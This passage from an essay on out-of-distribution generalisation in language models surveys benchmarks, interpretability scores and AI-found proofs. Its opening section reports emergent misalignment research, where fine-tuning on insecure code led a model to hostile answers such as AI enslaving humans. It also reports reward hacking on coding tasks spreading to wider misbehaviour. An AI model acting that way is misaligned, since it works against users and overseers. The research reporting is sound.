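Further training on a narrow task can also change behaviour unrelated to the task. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't mention them. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to about 20 percent of a set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none.

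The effect disappeared when the user in each example asked for insecure code for a security class, even though the code was the same. So the model had apparently learned about the assistant's intentions as well as about code. Careless or malicious help with code fits a narrow rule about code and a broad rule, "act against the user", equally well, and training on examples of such help moved the model partly towards the broad rule.

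Later work has confirmed and partly explained emergent misalignment. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner and colleagues produced it by training models on bad medical advice, even in a model with only half a billion parameters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers reported that internal "toxic persona" features controlled the behaviour, and that training on a few hundred harmless examples restored the model's normal behaviour. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model which learned to cheat on programming tasks also behaved worse in other situations. Telling the model during training that the cheating was acceptable prevented most of this wider misbehaviour.

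Supervised learning on a few thousand examples can change a model's behaviour across subjects that the examples never mention, which would be impossible if the model learned only separate input-output pairs. This is useful, but the people who choose the examples may not foresee which general lesson the model will draw from them.

### What is unfamiliar to a model trained on the web

In the puzzle experiment, Bhatia knew exactly what the model had been trained on. It is much harder to tell which inputs are out of distribution for a large language model, because companies rarely publish their training data and the web contains something about nearly everything, so there are few inputs that could never have appeared in training.

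Training also has several stages. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an input counts as out of distribution if it is unlikely under the training data of at least one stage that matters for the task. A programming request in an odd format may resemble plenty of web text but none of the prompts used in supervised fine-tuning. If the model fails, it has probably misinterpreted the request, and more facts would not help.

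Researchers have to use substitutes for the unknown distribution. They can count public examples of a subject, train a small model of their own on known text, or look for signs of strain inside a finished model. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, did the last two. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "concepts" from a large dictionary. If an input needs many concepts, or rare ones, or if the combination fits the activity badly, the input is probably unlike the training data. The researchers combined these signs into an energy score:

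$$F(x) = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \ln \frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

where *x* is the model's internal activity at a token, *x̂* is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and *s* is the median reconstruction error in training. The strength of concept *i* is *z*ᵢ, and *p*ᵢ is how often that concept is active in training. At strength 1, a concept that is active 1 percent of the time adds 4.6 to the score, while one that is active half the time adds nothing.

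Suresh and colleagues trained a small model on TinyStories, which should contain practically no typing errors, and then added some to its inputs. The number of active concepts rose steadily with the share of misspelled words, and was nearly 30 percent higher when every word had an error. In this experiment, inputs left the training distribution gradually. The score was also useful for choosing examples for further training, since the model learned to cope with errors better from high-scoring texts than from low-scoring ones.

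The researchers then put typing errors into MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. With errors in only 5 percent of the words, accuracy fell from 66.7 to 51.0 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, from 82.1 to 74.9 for GPT-4o mini, and from 91.3 to 86.5 for GPT-5-thinking-nano. The number of active concepts rose in Llama, the only one of the three whose internals they could inspect, but this doesn't prove that the extra concepts caused the mistakes. Typing errors are also common on the web, so misspelled exam questions are unusual for these models but not wholly unlike their training data.

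### Rare programming languages

Programming offers a cleaner comparison, because researchers can pose the same problem in a common language and a rare one. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) uses 80 short problems and five languages that people invented mostly for amusement. Brainfuck has eight commands, Whitespace consists entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and a program in Shakespeare looks like the script of a play. The paper classes a language as "out of distribution" if it is scarce on GitHub, the main public site for code. Python is the subject of about 685,000 repositories there.

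The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. None of the five models solved more than 11.2 percent of the problems in the rare languages, even with the documentation in the prompt, and the problems they did solve were all among the easiest 20. Providing three worked examples raised the share solved by an average of 0.8 percentage points.

Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, later tested models again on four of these languages. This time the models could keep files and run as many trial programs as they liked before submitting an answer. The table shows how this affected GPT-5.4's results at its highest reasoning setting.

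| Language | Code collections on GitHub | Best score in EsoLang-Bench | Score with files and unlimited trial runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 100% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% | not tested |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% |

The low scores therefore measured what the model could do with little or no opportunity to try things out, rather than its full ability. Some of the original tests allowed up to five rounds of corrections from real error messages, but this was too few to make much difference.

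Scarcity doesn't explain the original scores very well either. Befunge-98 had the highest score although it is rarer than Brainfuck and Whitespace. These languages are hard by design, and a good Python programmer would struggle to write Brainfuck by hand.

The strongest models mostly avoided writing Brainfuck by hand. For one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 submitted a handwritten Brainfuck program of 1,884 characters, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated a Brainfuck program of 24,500 characters, which passed. When Sharma and colleagues banned such generators, Opus went from solving 64 of the 80 Brainfuck problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. Much of the models' success therefore came from replacing an unfamiliar task with the familiar one of writing Python.

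Other models did far worse. Opus averaged 86.9 percent over the four languages and Kimi K2.5 only 11.3 percent, although all six models in the study scored within 6.6 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of ordinary programming. As with the 100 copies of BERT, models with similar scores on familiar tasks differed greatly on unfamiliar ones.

FORM is a rare programming language that physicists use for long algebraic calculations. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, without documentation, no model wrote a valid program for any of 100 tasks. On 32 other problems, which were closer to general symbolic programming, GLM-5.3 completed 46.9 percent without documentation. So how well a model handles an unfamiliar language can depend on the kind of task.

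### New chains of familiar steps

Models often write out intermediate steps before answering, which gives them another way of making an unfamiliar problem familiar. A model that has learned to translate English into French and French into German can go from English to German in two steps, even if it has never seen the direct translation. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, published a bound in November 2026 for problems of this kind, where the steps are familiar but the whole chain is new:

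$$R_{\text{task}} \leq \frac{Bk}{\ln 2} \sum_{i=1}^{T} R_i$$

Here *R*_task is the average loss on the final answer, *T* is the number of steps, *k* is the number of tokens per step, and *R*ᵢ is the average loss at step *i* when the earlier steps are right. *B* is the largest loss a single token can have, which the theory limits in advance.

If the model picks a wrong token, it gave the right one a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that token is at least ln 2. The chance of a mistake at step *i* is therefore at most *kR*ᵢ/ln 2. The sum of these limits over all steps is an upper limit on the chance of any mistake, and *B* limits how bad the result can be if there is one. With 20 steps, one token per step and a loss of 0.001 at each step, the chance of any mistake is at most 2.9 percent.

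The model also has to learn the steps from finite data, which adds error. With *n* examples of each step, this extra error grows in proportion to √(*T*/*n*) for a chain of *T* steps, so a chain four times as long needs four times as many examples of each step to keep the error the same. In experiments, models trained on short chains could handle longer ones if they wrote out their steps, but failed without intermediate steps. Keeping an explicit record of the current state was crucial.

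If the steps themselves differ from those in training, the bound gains a term for each step, equal to the largest difference between training and deployment loss that any candidate model could have at that step. As with the earlier bounds for distribution shift, these terms can be too large for the guarantee to be useful. The theory also assumes that each step has one right output, which fits arithmetic better than writing a letter of condolence.

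### Proofs that no training set contained

Landgrebe and Smith wrote in 2024 that ChatGPT can respond only to prompts that relate to its training material. Mathematics now provides a severe test of the stronger claim that models can answer only what their training contains.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof has 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). Alpöge says he guided the approach until Claude overtook him near the end (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz,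 *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). No training set can have contained a proof, because nobody had one before.

Other results went against what the training text would have suggested. Models that could only repeat probable text would have repeated the accepted assumptions instead. Many researchers expected the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how fast the work grows with the size of the matrices, to be 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, November 2026) describes OpenAI's AI-generated proof that the exponent is 9/4. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refutes two assumptions on which computer scientists had based many other results, using a proof that an internal Anthropic model produced.

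These proofs rule out the strong version of the claim. They don't rule out a weaker version, because the models' training data included the problems and an enormous amount of the relevant mathematics, though not the new proofs. A new proof may also consist largely of familiar kinds of step, but if that counts as staying within the training material, so does most of what human mathematicians do.

The proofs are less informative about supervised learning. The models behind them start with next-token prediction, but today's leading models also go through a great deal of reinforcement learning, so the results don't establish that a finite set of examples to copy would have been enough. Mathematics also suits this combination of methods unusually well, because a model can fail a thousand times and still succeed if one proof passes the checker, whereas a pharmacy assistant has to be right on nearly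 every call.

Models perform much less evenly on work that no program can check. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the group's standard for its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are about equal on the group's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

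Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The test doesn't show that the tasks were out of distribution, since reports and analyses are common on the web. Some of the weakness is more likely due to the difficulty of judging a report. A model that can't tell a good draft from a mediocre one has no reason to try again, and training by automatic checks gives it little practice at telling them apart.

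### Information gathered during use

Wang and colleagues argue that no practical adjustment of a model's parameters can handle certain inputs, because the answer, such as the dentist's new closing time, depends on information that arrived after training or was never public. A system that can search, use tools, ask a person or decline to answer can deal with some of these inputs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this conclusion is true almost by definition, since adding resources can't reduce what a system can do.

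They also list exact calculation among the things parameters can't provide. This is less convincing, because small transformers have learned to add and multiply long numbers after suitable training. A calculator is still more reliable and uses less compute, so the practical advice to use one still holds.

In dialogue, a model can get missing information by asking the other person. Landgrebe and Smith's strongest point was that transcripts leave out much of the context, but an assistant doesn't need a dataset containing all of that context if it can ask "Paris in France or Paris in Texas?" The answer becomes part of the input and turns an ambiguous request into an ordinary one.

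This works only if the model can detect that it lacks something. Bhatia's puzzle solver had almost complete confidence in its wrong moves, so a rule that called for help when confidence was low would not have triggered. The car-wash question contains everything needed to answer it, so a web search for the distance would not help.

The model also has to be able to use what it finds. Sharma and colleagues tried to give weaker models the strongest models' method, but written advice to build a generator, reuse its parts and test them made little difference. A small library of working helper code, without solutions to any of the problems, raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 12 to 64 of the 80 Brainfuck problems and GPT-5.4 mini from 5 to 53, but Claude Haiku 4.5 only from 4 to 7. Allowing more trial runs helped the models that were already making progress but barely helped the others.

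Learning from experience over a longer period is harder still. Epoch AI had models play part of the card game Earthborne Rangers up to 30 times, gave them the rulebook and a database of the cards, and encouraged them to take notes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed no improvement, and all stayed far below an expert's score of 20 out of 21. A poor decision in a long game, or a tactless remark to someone who calls every week, may do its damage much later, whereas a programming error shows up as soon as the program runs.
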